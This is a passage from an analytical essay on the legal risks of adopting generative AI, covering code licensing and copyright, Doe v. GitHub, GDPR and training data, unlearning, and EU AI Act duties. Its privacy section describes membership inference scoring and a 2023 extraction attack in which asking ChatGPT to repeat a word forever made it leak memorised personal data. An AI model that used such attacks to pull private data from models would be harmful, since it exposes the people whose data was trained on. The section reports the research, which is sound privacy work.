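The remedy would help, but memorisation would still be a problem. Permissive licences usually require attribution, and a model that reproduces an MIT-licensed function without its notice leaves the firm in breach of the licence. The stakes are much lower, since the firm can comply by adding a few lines of text and never has to open its own source. But it needs to know where the function came from, and the assistant's output may not show that. Programmers also sometimes paste GPL code into projects they label as permissive, so checking each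 project's licence file would not be enough to vet the training set. The FSFE points to a similar effort, the Dutch project GPT-NL, whose makers curated a collection of public and permissively licensed material to reduce the risk of infringement.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main American lawsuit over Copilot centred on attribution. In 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over code they had published under open-source licences. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing "essentially verbatim" copies of their work. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that forbids removing copyright management information, such as an author's name or the licence terms. Damages under that section start at $2,500 per violation, so losing could have been very expensive for the defendants.

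The trial judge dismissed the DMCA claim in 2024 because the programmers had not shown that the tools were likely to produce identical code, as reported in Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* (2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from a copy of an existing work. The programmers had also argued that the companies stripped the notices during training. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers had forfeited it, so another plaintiff could still try it.

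The decision is narrow. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting the defendants, welcomes it in *Doe v. Github* (2026) but concedes that generated code "can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability". The programmers' two contract claims, which concern the open-source licences themselves, were not part of the appeal. By that stage the complaint contained no claim for ordinary copyright infringement, so the court had no reason to decide whether a near-copy of GPL code infringes, which is the question Bjarnason's argument depends on. The case also did not involve any of Copilot's customers.

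### Rewriting code to change its licence

Programmers have also begun deliberately using AI to replace copyleft code. Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software* describes a dispute over chardet, a library that detects a text file's character encoding. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained it since 2012, released version 7.0 under the MIT licence and called it a "ground-up" rewrite. He had written a design document, started Claude Code in an empty folder with no access to the old source, and told it not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code.

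Copyright allows anyone to write a new program that does the same job as an old one. Careful companies do this in a "clean room", using programmers who have never seen the original. Blanchard had worked on the original for years, and Claude's training data may well have included it. Telling a model not to use something does not remove what it has memorised. Whether the new version infringes depends on how much of the old code's expression it contains, and someone would have to compare the two to find out.

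The MIT licence on version 7.0 is doubtful for another reason. If Claude made the expressive choices, there may be no copyright for Blanchard to license, and anyone could use the code without crediting him.

### Code that nobody can license

The FSFE applies the same reasoning to all wholly generated code. A licence is permission from a copyright owner, so if nobody owns the code, nobody can attach conditions to it, including copyleft conditions. Bjarnason's card on code covers only the danger of copying other people's work, but his point about ownership also applies to code. It may affect more firms, because code can lack a human author even when the model has copied nobody, while contamination can occur only if the model reproduces someone's code.

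If generated code has no copyright, the firms with most to lose are those that give a program away under the GPL and sell a separate licence to customers who don't want to share their own source. Those customers wouldn't need to buy the separate licence, because the GPL would be unenforceable. Contractors would also have a problem, because they often promise to transfer the copyright in what they write, and they would have none to transfer for generated code.

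Most software mixes human and generated work, though. The FSFE compares such a program to *Zarya of the Dawn*, because a developer who designs the structure and chooses how the parts fit together can own the whole without owning every generated function. Code that a person wrote and a model only corrected also keeps its copyright protection. The FSFE therefore advises developers to plan the program themselves and keep a record of what they contributed.

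Some open-source project leaders refuse all AI-generated contributions because checking each one would be too much work. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that supports such projects, instead asks contributors to log which tool and version they used and how it helped. Both policies depend on contributors' honesty, since it is nearly impossible to tell who or what wrote a given line. In *The AI Authorship Distraction*, Cooper extends this problem into a general objection to the human authorship requirement. He argues that nobody can audit how people use these tools, so denying copyright to AI-assisted work rewards those who hide their use of AI. He is right about the incentive, but hiding it is a poor plan for a business, because a firm that sues over copied code can expect the defendant to demand its development records.

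Firms are using the tools anyway. Techdirt reports that more and more professional programmers have AI write major elements of their projects, and that some top engineers say they have stopped coding altogether. Their employers are not necessarily being reckless, because a firm that runs its software on its own servers, or ships it only in compiled form, already relies more on secrecy than on copyright to keep rivals from copying it. Asay, in *Artificial Code*, expects more firms to turn to trade secrets and patents as copyright protects less of what they produce.

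Better tools make the ownership problem worse. In 2023 Bjarnason was writing mainly about autocompletion, where a programmer typed much of the code and accepted suggestions. He expected that building generation into a larger creative tool would produce a mix of human and machine work that copyright was more likely to protect. An agent that writes an entire module from a one-paragraph request leaves much less human work in the result, and under the Copyright Office's current view the request does not count as human authorship.

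## Personal data, confidential data and regulators

Training data contains people's private details as well as their copyrighted work, and people have separate legal rights over those details. In his card *Privacy*, Bjarnason warns that vendors seem to train on personal data, both scraped from the web and supplied by their customers. He adds that vendors cannot reliably remove this data from a model, and that attackers can often extract it. He also tells readers never to enter confidential data into hosted AI software.

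These warnings concern two legal duties that the card doesn't separate. The vendor is responsible for the personal data it trains on, while the adopter is responsible for what its own staff type into the tool, even if the vendor trained the model lawfully. The law firm Linklaters made this distinction in 2023. The firm found it hard to see how generating programming code could breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but thought that entering a lot of personal data was likely to cause problems whatever the status of the model.

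### What attackers can learn from a model

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a model trained on it. Models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text they have never seen. The attacker therefore measures the model's prediction error $L$ on the record and compares it with the error of a reference model that never had the record:

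$$s(x) = L_{\text{ref}}(x) - L_{\text{model}}(x)$$

A high score suggests that the record was in the training data. The reference model corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict. If a clinic trained a model on letters to its HIV patients, a high score for one letter would suggest that its recipient has HIV.

Bjarnason's claim that attackers "can discover" whether specific data was in a training set is too strong for the largest models. Duan and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat guessing in most settings, partly because the models had been trained on each text only about once. The attacks work better on a small model trained many times on a small set of records, such as one a firm has fine-tuned on its own customer files.

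Extraction, which exploits memorisation, is the more serious attack because the attacker doesn't need to have the record already. Carlini and colleagues (2021), whom Bjarnason cites, generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early language model, and picked out 1,800 passages to which the model appeared to assign unusually high probability. They confirmed that 604 came from its training data, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to produce training data instead, and about $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages. OpenAI blocked that trick, but it showed that a model can hold personal data that it doesn't reveal in ordinary use.

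### Where machine unlearning stands

Bjarnason wrote in 2023 that machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model, was "still immature", and it remains so. The sure way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the data, which is far too expensive to do for every request. One paper on his reference list, by Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a way to reduce the retraining by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one of them. This method doesn't suit a single very large model.

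Researchers have therefore tried to adjust a finished model until it performs badly on the unwanted text, but the model often retains the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods and found that models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. When the researchers compressed the same models to 4-bit precision, a routine step for running a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

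Canadian privacy regulators' inquiry into OpenAI shows what a leading vendor does instead of removing a person's data from a model already trained on it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* on the inquiry, OpenAI now masks names and phone numbers in the data before training, blocks certain details about public figures from ChatGPT's answers, and handles corrections by having the model look up current information on the web. It has also retired the older models.

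### What staff type into a chatbot

Bjarnason writes that pasting confidential data into a ChatGPT window "is effectively leaking it". This is a good warning for people with free personal accounts, because consumer services may train on what they enter. In 2025, Anthropic began training on consumer chats unless users opted out, and keeping data for up to five years if they allowed training.

Business contracts were already different when he made the card. On 1 March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API, which developers use to connect their software to the model. His reference list includes a news story about the change. Vendors' business terms now typically rule out training on inputs unless the customer agrees, and limit how long the vendor keeps them. OpenAI has kept API logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing.

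For personal data, the EU's GDPR also requires a processor agreement between the controller, the firm that decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, a company that handles it on the firm's behalf. The agreement must bind the processor to the controller's instructions and to security and deletion duties. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal account bypasses the agreement, and the firm may have broken the law even if nobody else reads the complaint. With a proper agreement, using a chatbot is legally much like using hosted email, which Bjarnason's warning does not take into account.

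But a court can override a vendor's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve chat output that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted the logs as possible evidence of copying. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to keep them, including those from its paid Team plan and ordinary API customers. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later made OpenAI hand over 20 million consumer conversations, with identifying details removed.

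The order did not cover the Enterprise plan or customers with a zero-retention agreement. A firm with confidential data should therefore prefer a vendor that never stores its data to one that promises to delete it later. Bjarnason's rule from the law chapter, to trust only what you can verify, is hard to follow here because customers cannot inspect a vendor's servers to check that it follows its retention clause.

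The card's claim about human reviewers also mixes up two kinds of data. Bjarnason writes that a "small army of underpaid workers" reviews much of the training data, and cites *Time*'s 2023 report on Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour. Those workers labelled violent and sexual text to help OpenAI build a filter, and the report doesn't show that they read customers' business documents. Reviewers do read some chats, though. OpenAI promised the Canadian regulators that it would warn signed-out ChatGPT users that it may review their chats and train on them.

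### The GDPR argument against training

Bjarnason made his fullest free argument about the vendor's duty soon after Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Bjarnason, in *GDPR and American AIs*, reasons in four steps:

1. A company may collect personal data only for a specific purpose, and a general-purpose model has none.
2. OpenAI did not have people's consent.
3. If it argued that people consent by posting in public, it would have to let them erase the data later.
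4. Nobody can make a model of GPT-4's size forget.

Bjarnason concluded that this generation of language models "just might not be compatible with the GDPR". In a note that April, he called Italy's demands "just basic GDPR compliance".

The second step contains a mistake. Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR, and vendors mostly rely on another, "legitimate interests", which lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and does not override the rights of the people concerned. The erasure problem remains, since people can object to such processing and may then have a right to deletion.

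In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on AI models. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, depending on the case. It also said that a model can contain personal data even though it consists of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a vendor trained a model unlawfully, regulators may fine the vendor or, where proportionate, order it to erase the data or the model.

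The Board also considered a firm that deploys a model its vendor trained unlawfully. If the model still holds personal data, the firm should have made an appropriate check, before using it, of where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach. The check should be more thorough for riskier uses. If the vendor has made the model truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of its later use.

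This is the best support in European law for Bjarnason's view that a vendor's wrongdoing can expose the customer to liability. The exposure is still limited, because the firm is liable for its own failure to check and not for the vendor's scraping. A firm that asks the vendor about its data, searches for rulings and keeps a record of both has a reasonable defence.

### How the cases he relied on ended

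Italy's regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Meyer (2023) reported in *Italy bans ChatGPT* that the regulator's complaints included ChatGPT's false statements about people. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI agreed to changes. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training without an adequate legal basis and failing to report a data breach. OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, and challenged it in court.

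The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has that base. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) records that OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block, and that Ireland's regulator recognised it in February 2024. The court held that the case belonged to Ireland from then on. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm notes that other national regulators had already sent their files to Ireland, and expects the Irish regulator to take up the original allegations.

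Bjarnason predicted that OpenAI might face fines from many countries at once because it had no base in the EU, but its Irish office removed that danger. He may still have been right about the substance, since the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) considers the findings against OpenAI difficult to contest. However, it calls the fine the only final decision of its kind in Europe, so an adopter that follows the Board's advice and looks for rulings against its vendor will find very little.

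The jurisdiction rule also gives adopters a reason to ask where a vendor is based. A vendor without an EU establishment still faces each national regulator separately, and in January 2025 the Garante acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within days of when it became famous.

After a three-year inquiry, Canadian federal and provincial regulators reported on 6 May 2026 that OpenAI had collected too much personal information for its early models, without valid consent. The federal commissioner treated the complaint as conditionally resolved because of OpenAI's new safeguards. British Columbia and Alberta left it unresolved because their laws set different conditions for consent, and they found that models based on scraped data violate those laws. OpenAI had already retired the early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so customers lost nothing as a result of the findings.

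Only the American case ended with deleted models. Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever, had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition that it sold to other businesses. In a settlement that the US Federal Trade Commission made final in May 2021, the company agreed to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos. The settlement is a precedent for losing an AI tool because of a regulator's action. But Everalbum had misled its users about what it did with their pictures, which is easier to prove than a wrong done by scraping the public web. Its models were also far cheaper to replace than a leading language model.

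The EU may now weaken the argument against training. On 21 October 2026, its member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a new article would explicitly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, so adopters as well as vendors could use it. The privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The package isn't law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

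### Bjarnason's rules and Europe's

In *How to regulate AI*, an essay from early 2023, Bjarnason assumes that companies building AI into their products will cause more trouble than individual criminals. He thinks effective rules are easy to write, but that neither the industry nor the authorities want them because they would reduce profits. He later described the essay as a thought exercise. The EU has since adopted weaker versions of some of his proposals in its AI Act.

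| Bjarnason's proposal | EU law in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Whoever hosts an AI service is liable for its output as a publisher | No general rule of this kind |
| Tools attach a disclosure to generated content | Chatbots must identify themselves, and generators must mark their output |
| Training only on opt-in or permissively licensed data | Vendors must respect copyright owners' opt-outs |
| Vendors publish all their training data | Vendors publish a summary |
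| Heavy fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for vendors of general-purpose models |

Bjarnason expected critics to say that opt-in training would "nuke the entire AI industry from orbit". He replied that it would burst the bubble but push companies towards better products. Opt-in training would also solve the adopter's problem of not knowing what is in a model. The publisher rule, however, would increase the legal risk for many adopters. His example is Microsoft's liability for Bing Chat, which Microsoft built on OpenAI's model, making it an adopter itself. Any firm that hosted a chatbot for its customers would be in the same position. Ordinary law already imposes some of this liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

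In April 2023 Bjarnason endorsed a policy brief arguing that the AI Act should not exclude general-purpose AI, which he considered riskier than specialised tools. The Act does cover such models. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, legislators added a section on them after ChatGPT appeared, and only the European Commission enforces it.

Since August 2025, vendors releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU have needed a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs from text and data mining. They must also publish the training summary on a Commission template, listing the main datasets and, for scraped material, the most heavily used web domains. The Commission has been able to fine vendors since August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so an adopter using an older model may find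 no summary.

Most adopters have much lighter duties. They must label deepfakes. They must also label generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that fine-tunes a model usually takes on the vendor's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Few customers will approach that threshold.

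The heavier duties for adopters apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, where they must arrange human oversight and keep logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments that the member states approved in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new dates are December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Discrimination law and the GDPR already apply to such uses.

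### Abuse material and the people who use the platforms

In a 2026 post on whether his views had hardened, Bjarnason writes that the prevalence of child sexual abuse material on many AI platforms "exposes anybody who uses them to liability", and points to Grok.

In 2023, Stanford researcher David Thiel found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse through links in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

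But the claim about "anybody" is legally wrong. The main American offences require a person to knowingly possess, receive or distribute such material, and British law also protects people who had no reason to suspect what they had. An accountant who asks Grok to summarise a spreadsheet does not commit an offence just because a stranger used the same service to make an illegal picture. Paying for the service does not normally make a firm an accomplice either.

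Some adopters do have reason to worry. An employee who deliberately generates such an image commits a serious crime, possibly on the firm's equipment. A firm that downloads a scraped image collection to train its own model may store illegal files, and would be in serious trouble if it discovered and kept them. A firm that puts an image generator on its own website is the most exposed. American law requires online services to report apparent abuse material once they know of it, and since May 2026 many platforms that host users' content have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent.

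Customers who have done nothing wrong can still lose access to an AI service. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, even for people who had only used it for text.
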